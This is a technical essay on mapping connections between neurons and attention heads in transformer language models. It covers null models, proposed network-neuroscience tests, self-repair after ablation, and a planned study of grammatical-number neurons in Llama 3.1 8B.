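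Some evidence suggests that flow about a chosen message can help identify useful connections. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) compared the flow on each edge of trained networks with how pruning that edge changed the output. Pruning edges by their ratio of bias-related to accuracy-related flow gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than a randomised control. This result concerns flow about chosen messages, which the squared derivative does not measure.

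For a language model, the direct test is to change the target's activation, along with any likely copies of it, and measure the effect on the answer.

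## What a map of edges shows about the computation

Researchers may use a list of strong edges to make wider claims, for instance that 50 neurons in a layer process grammatical number, or that most of the information in a model flows through a few hubs. Before making such a claim, they need to know what the map leaves out and how much of it would also appear in a randomised network. The claim should then make a prediction about the model's behaviour that could prove false.

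### What the map leaves out

Squared edges do not distinguish a neuron that strengthens a direction from one that weakens it. Suppose a SiLU neuron has g = 1, value weights equal to a direction r of length 1, gate weights orthogonal to r, and the write vector 0.1·r. Since φ(1) is 0.731, each extra unit along r makes the neuron add 0.073 along r. A second neuron with the same reading weights and the write vector −0.1·r subtracts 0.073 instead. The squared edges into and out of the two neurons are identical.

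*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* calls these two types enrichment and depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between value weights and write vector is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones, so a typical early neuron reinforces what its value branch reads and a typical late one reduces it. A single neuron's effect can also change sign with its gate value g. At g = −1, φ is −0.269, so the first neuron above removes 0.027 for each unit along r. Gerstner and Schütze note this reversal when the gate is slightly closed.

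In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026), Oh, Ahn and Yu measured the sign with derivatives. They averaged each neuron's gradient over a set of tokens and took its dot product with the neuron's write vector. In three 405-million-parameter models with ordinary GELU layers, the product was negative for 83.2 per cent of neurons, compared with about half before training. Most neurons therefore wrote against the direction they responded to. The early layers of the gated models differ, perhaps partly because of their architecture. In a gated neuron, the gate's output multiplies the value weights, so a gate that is usually slightly closed reverses the sign given by the weights alone. The signed average in the earlier specification would show whether this happens in a particular layer.

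Oh and colleagues also classified every neuron by its effects. Only about one in 12 clearly changed the scores for the next token, and most of those were in the last quarter of the network. Seven in ten neurons worked against their own input direction and affected later layers but had little direct effect on the scores. Judging neurons only by the tokens they promote would therefore miss most of their effects.

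A local map changes with the prompt, and even the sign of an edge can reverse, so a map averaged over many prompts may not describe any single prompt well.

### Null models

Any large map will contain some hubs and clusters, whether or not training produced them. A null model keeps chosen properties of the network and randomises the rest, to show what values of a statistic to expect from the kept properties alone. *A Path Already Walked* recommends preserving the architecture, the layer order, the density (the share of possible edges that are present) and the degree of each node (its number of edges).

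Swapping edges preserves each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing edges, as well as the number of edges between each pair of layers. Suppose neurons A and B in layer 5 have edges A→C and B→D to neurons in layer 9. The researcher replaces them with A→D and B→C, unless one of those edges already exists. After many swaps, the choice of partners is close to random.

The choice of null model can decide the result. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of artificial networks wired like a brain over randomly wired ones disappeared when the comparison networks had the same degrees. The comparison used five rewired networks with three runs each.

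A null model that preserves more of a network's structure supports a more specific conclusion. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) simulates activity on the wiring diagram of an insect larva's brain. Randomised networks with the same degrees and connection weights reproduced the overall size of the response, but the route that inputs took depended on the exact wiring. A second null also preserved the pattern of connections among 18 classes of cells. If a property of the real network differs from this null, it must depend on which individual cells within those classes connect.

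An untrained copy of the model is another useful comparison. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped residual stream coordinates with correlated activations into communities, which explained more of each block's Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes did. But this was already true in all 32 layers of OLMo 3 7B before training, when the effect was largest, so it can't be evidence of learning. Blocks also amplified the coordinates that linked several communities. That pattern was absent before training, but it was significant in 14 layers a third of the way through and in 24 at the end.

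For MLP layers, Oh and colleagues used a different null from edge swaps. They kept every neuron's input weights and every write vector but shuffled which write vector went with which neuron. This leaves the derivatives of the neurons with respect to the layer's input unchanged but alters those of the layer's output. They then measured the symmetry of the layer's Jacobian, which is how closely the effect of one direction on another matches the reverse effect. In every trained model, the real pairing gave a more symmetric Jacobian than any shuffled pairing. A difference also appeared in models trained on text with its tokens in random order, so it is not specific to learning language.

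### Eight proposed tests

*A Path Already Walked* lists eight claims that researchers could test on transformers, each with a result that would count against it.

| Test | Claim | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world structure | Maps are more small-world than matched nulls, and summaries of hubs improve predictions | The index is at null level and hub summaries add nothing |
| Rich-club ordering | High-degree units link to one another more than in nulls, and are important to the model | Linking is at or below null level, or the overlap with important units is random |
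| Modularity | Communities match independently labelled functions, such as copying or refusal | The match is no better than random |
| Communication | A mixture of routing rules predicts behaviour better than any single rule | One rule does as well |
| Motifs | Profiles of small recurring subgraphs group fine-tuned models by behaviour | The profiles disappear under calibrated nulls |
| Steering | Units that control-theory measures pick out overlap with the best steering targets found by patching | The two sets do not overlap |
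| Cost and efficiency | Trained models trade depth and compute against efficiency better than matched alternatives | Other reasonable definitions of cost remove the effect |
| Changing connectivity | Stretches of text produce recurring connectivity states linked to behaviour | The states do not predict behaviour on held-out text |

These are proposals without results. The paper presents the first two as the most direct applications of network neuroscience and the last two as exploratory, and gives no estimate of how likely any of the claims are to be true. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published results from running the tests on gated MLP neurons.

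**Small-world structure.** A small-world network combines tight local clusters with short paths between distant nodes. The index is

σ = (C/C_rand) / (L/L_rand)

where C is the average clustering coefficient, L is the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, and "rand" marks averages over the null networks. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other.

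Suppose six nodes form two triangles, ABC and DEF, joined by a link between C and D. The clustering coefficient is 1 for A, B, E and F and 1/3 for C and D, so the average over all six nodes is 0.78. The average path length is 1.8. There are 54 networks on these nodes with the same degrees, and together they have an average clustering coefficient of 0.21 and an average path length of 1.62. The small-world index is therefore (0.78/0.21)/(1.8/1.62), or about 3.3, well above the value of 1 expected from a random network.

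Suppose each node is in its own layer and the null also preserves the number of edges between each pair of layers. No edge can move, so every null network is identical to the original. This makes σ exactly 1, even though the same map looks strongly small-world under the null without this constraint.

This test does not work on a single gated layer. Edges run from inputs to neurons and never between neurons, so no triangles can form. Clustering is therefore zero in the map and in every null that preserves the layers, so σ is undefined. A researcher needs units from at least three layers. They also need a threshold, because nearly every pair of units has a nonzero derivative, and a map that keeps every permitted edge cannot be randomised. *A Path Already Walked* recommends fixing the density before computing σ and reporting how the result changes with the threshold.

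The failure condition is too lenient because the claim has two parts but counts as failed only if both are wrong. A stricter study would count the claim as failed if either part were wrong.

*Looking Inside LLMs* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It linked attention heads with similar activations and compared the resulting graphs with random graphs that had the same node degrees. Its index uses efficiency, the average of 1 divided by path length, so it works even when some nodes have no path between them. Later checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B generally had a higher index and predicted the answers to reasoning problems better. The same association held across different models.

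Many other quantities change as a model trains, so the association among checkpoints is weak evidence that small-world structure helps reasoning. Graphs built from similarity also tend to contain triangles, because two heads that resemble a third often resemble each other. A null model that preserves only degrees does not reproduce this tendency. A pruning experiment by Huang and colleagues is more informative. When they removed fewer weights from heads whose links stayed mostly within one community, perplexity was up to 20 per cent lower than with other ways of dividing the cuts. A head's position in the graph therefore helped to predict its importance, although the links were not causal.

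**Rich-club ordering.** In a rich club, the best-connected nodes are unusually well connected to one another. The measure is

Φ_norm(k) = Φ(k)/Φ_rand(k)

where Φ(k) is the share of possible links present among nodes with a degree above k. In the six-node example, only C and D have more than two links, and they are linked to each other, so Φ(2) is 1. The same link is present in 42 of the 54 null networks, so Φ_rand(2) is 0.78 and the ratio is 1.29. This passes the proposed threshold of 1, yet more than three-quarters of the null networks have the same "club". A researcher therefore has to compare Φ with the whole distribution of null values, not only with their average.

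Hubs in the same MLP layer cannot link to one another, so a club of neurons has to span several layers. The null model therefore has to preserve the layer order. Each neuron's scale is also arbitrary and has to be corrected before thresholding, since rescaling a neuron could otherwise turn it into a hub.

The second part of the test compares the hubs with the units that matter on held-out prompts. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, if the top 1 per cent by degree and the top 1 per cent by importance were unrelated, they would share between one and two neurons on average. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling the top 1 per cent of units by degree in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models reduced accuracy by 45.4 to 69.8 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for random units. Disabling the most active units reduced it by at least 20 per cent. This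 experiment is evidence that hubs matter, but it does not measure whether they link to one another.

### Maps of attention heads

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), the closest empirical study to this programme, maps links between the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The weight-based links measure how strongly an earlier head's output can enter the queries, keys or values of a later one. The correlation-based links measure how the lengths of two heads' outputs correlate over about 50,000 tokens, after removing the part of each explained by the length of the residual stream.

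The heads in this model come in groups of four that share key and value weights. Within a layer, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in different groups. A community-detection algorithm with no information about the groups placed 79.5 per cent of an average group's heads in the same community. When Li and colleagues shuffled the group labels within layers, the figure was 68.5 per cent. This baseline is presumably high because heads in the same layer often end up in the same community regardless of group. The method can therefore recover a structure that the model's designers built in, but the results provide little evidence about what the model learned.

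A test on GPT-2 Small is more informative about learning. Earlier researchers had used patching to identify 26 heads with seven roles in the name task. Li and colleagues compared those roles with communities found from correlations on ordinary text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was 0.41 with the simpler correlation measure and 0.37 with the corrected one. It was about 0.17 with shuffled role labels and 0.05 in a model with random weights. Correlations can therefore help identify candidates for a circuit, though the match is far from complete.

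The weight-based and correlation-based maps of Llama-3.1-8B had little in common, so neither can replace the other. The correlation between their link strengths was 0.075 overall, and it fell from 0.173 in the first third of the layers to 0.011 in the last third.

Li and colleagues did not include MLP layers or intervene on any head. It is therefore unknown whether derivative-based edges between gated neurons would resemble either map, or whether communities found from those edges would match known functions.

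### Large weights that do nothing useful

The Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) shows why weights alone can mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then multiplied out the matrices to get a direct weight between every pair of units that could interact, about 331 million weights in total.

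They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they removed it, so harmful weights have negative scores. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions:

½ · average over text of Var_p(a)

Here, a lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance is calculated using the model's predicted probabilities p. A weight matters far less when it promotes a token with a very low probability. For example, if a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token, its effectiveness is 0.125 when that token has a probability of 0.5, but about 0.0005, or about 250 times less, when the probability is 0.001.

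The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. This weight was harmful whenever it had an effect, but about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Across the model, many large weights were useless and some small ones were important. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent increased it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

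However, this did not produce a map simple enough to read. Nearly half of a random sample of weights had a positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that even after removing the least helpful weights, preserving 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take 2.4 per cent of the weights, which is more weights than the original model has parameters.

The model has one layer, a ReLU MLP and no normalisation, so these proportions may not hold in large gated models. Derivative-based edges avoid part of the problem because they account for whether the gate is open on real text. But they can still be large when the change affects only implausible tokens, and a squared edge does not show whether its effect improves or worsens the predictions.

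### Removing a neuron and the model's response

Removing a unit can make its role look smaller than it is, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues described this self-repair in the Chinchilla 7B language model, in which later layers compensated for a removed layer. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families after removing individual attention heads on ordinary training text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. They traced part of it to normalisation and part to small sets of neurons that normally counteract the removed head.

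In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this opposition is present all along. They tested four models with gated MLPs, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on classifying statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right answer. They varied the values of these core neurons in steps between those for a true statement and those for a matching false one, and measured how much each later unit supported the answer.

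They describe the response of a later unit as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the core neuron at its normal value, λ = 0 puts it halfway between its values for the two statements, and λ = −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 counteracted the core neurons and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three settings of λ predicted the units' values at two intermediate settings with a median error of about 9 per cent of each unit's range.

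Suppose a later unit has own = 0.2 and γ = −0.6. It normally contributes −0.4 to the right answer, and 0.2 when the core neuron is at its midpoint. If the core neuron's direct contribution falls by 2.0 and all other contributions stay the same, the model's preference falls by only 1.4. The later unit offsets the other 0.6, or 30 per cent, because it has stopped opposing a signal that is no longer there, although this looks like a repair.

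If this account is right, a signed map of the intact model should already show which units will appear to repair it. A squared map would show a link but not whether it opposes or reinforces the core neuron. The slope also tended to be steeper where the core neuron's write vector lined up with the later unit's reading weights (rank correlation 0.73). These results come from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose later units whose write vectors promoted or suppressed words about truth, so the balance between opposing and reinforcing units may differ elsewhere.

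The analysis also shows why setting a neuron to zero can be a poor way to remove its signal. Suppose its activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement moves its activation past the value it has on the false statement. Setting the activation to the midpoint, 2, removes the difference exactly.

Both difficulties have precedents in neuroscience. In 2023, Randi and colleagues published an atlas of signal propagation in the worm *C. elegans*, and the neurons' measured influence on one another differed from what the anatomy suggested. In 2022, Fakhar and Hilgetag tested lesion methods on an artificial network, where, unlike in a brain, an experimenter can remove any combination of units and restore them exactly. This makes it possible to check what a lesion method gets right.

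### Whether the same neurons recur

A circuit is a set of units that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuits recur from example to example and differ from those for other tasks. They used five models with gated MLPs and six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions. They estimated each unit's influence with either integrated gradients or relevance patching, and selected the top 10 per cent of units for each of 1,000 examples per task.

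The table shows the results with integrated gradients. A unit counts as recurring if it appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. The last row shows how much more accuracy a task lost from removing its own recurring units than from removing another task's.

| | Attention heads and whole MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit made up of recurring units | 88.6% | 3.9% |
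| Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Whole components recurred reliably, but largely because every task needed them. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Neurons were much more specific to a task, but few recurred across its examples. Those few were still more than chance would produce, since almost no neurons would have appeared in half of the circuits if each example had selected 10 per cent of them at random. In most tasks, though not the name task, removing the recurring neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of random neurons from outside the set.

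These results limit what can be concluded from an averaged neuron map. A neuron with a strong average edge may be one of the few that matter on many examples, but the map will miss most of the neurons active in a particular example's circuit. Arora and colleagues' 200-neuron circuits for verb agreement came from sentences that all followed the same template, where the same neurons would be expected to recur much more often.

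The circuits also depended on the estimator. For the same task, integrated gradients and relevance patching found recurring neuron circuits that shared only 16 per cent of their combined neurons. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse-autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific. A claim about a neuron map should therefore include how often its edges recur on individual prompts and whether other methods also find them.

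### A study of one gated layer

We can turn the earlier specification for Llama 3.1 8B into a test of whether the 50 neurons with the strongest edges from the singular-plural direction contribute more to choosing the right verb form than comparable neurons in the same layer.

1. **Fix the specification.** Keep the earlier prompts, including the 40 held-out pairs, and hold out 40 more with a different sentence structure, to see whether the result extends beyond the template. Choose the layer, the number of neurons and the criteria for failure before looking at any held-out results.

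2. **Check that the layer matters.** On a separate set of pairs, set every neuron in the layer to the midpoint between its singular and plural values. If the model's preference for the right verb hardly changes, choose another layer, because this one can't test the claim.

3. **Compute the derivative map.** Calculate the specified edge for every neuron in the layer. Store the signed effects and the separate gate and value contributions, and record how often each of the top 50 neurons also ranks highly on individual prompts.

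4. **Perturb a sample of edges.** Take 100 neurons from the top of the ranking, 100 at random, and 100 with small derivatives but large gate or value weights along the source direction. Compare the derivative with the finite effect of a full step in both directions. If the ranking changes substantially, use finite effects for the whole layer.

5. **Build the null.** For each of the top 50 neurons, draw a random neuron with a similar overall sensitivity, measured as the average squared gradient norm times the squared length of the write vector. This is the closest equivalent of preserving degree in a single layer. Repeat the draw to make 999 matched sets. As a separate check on the edges, repeat the map with directions taken from differences between unrelated sentences, scaled to the same length.

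6. **Predict behaviour.** On the held-out pairs, set the top 50 neurons to their midpoints and measure the loss of preference for the right verb. Do the same for the 999 matched sets, which takes about 80,000 short runs for the 40 original pairs. Repeat the intervention on an unrelated task.

The claim fails if 50 or more of the matched sets do at least as much damage as the top 50 neurons. It also fails as a claim about grammatical number if performance on the unrelated task drops just as much. If it fails only on the new sentence structure, the claim would be limited to the original template.

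To test whether the edges were needed, the researcher also ranks the neurons by how much their activations differ between singular and plural sentences, multiplied by the length of the write vector, and removes the top 50. If this does as much damage as removing the neurons selected from the derivative map, those neurons may still matter for verb agreement, but the map has added nothing to a simpler measurement.
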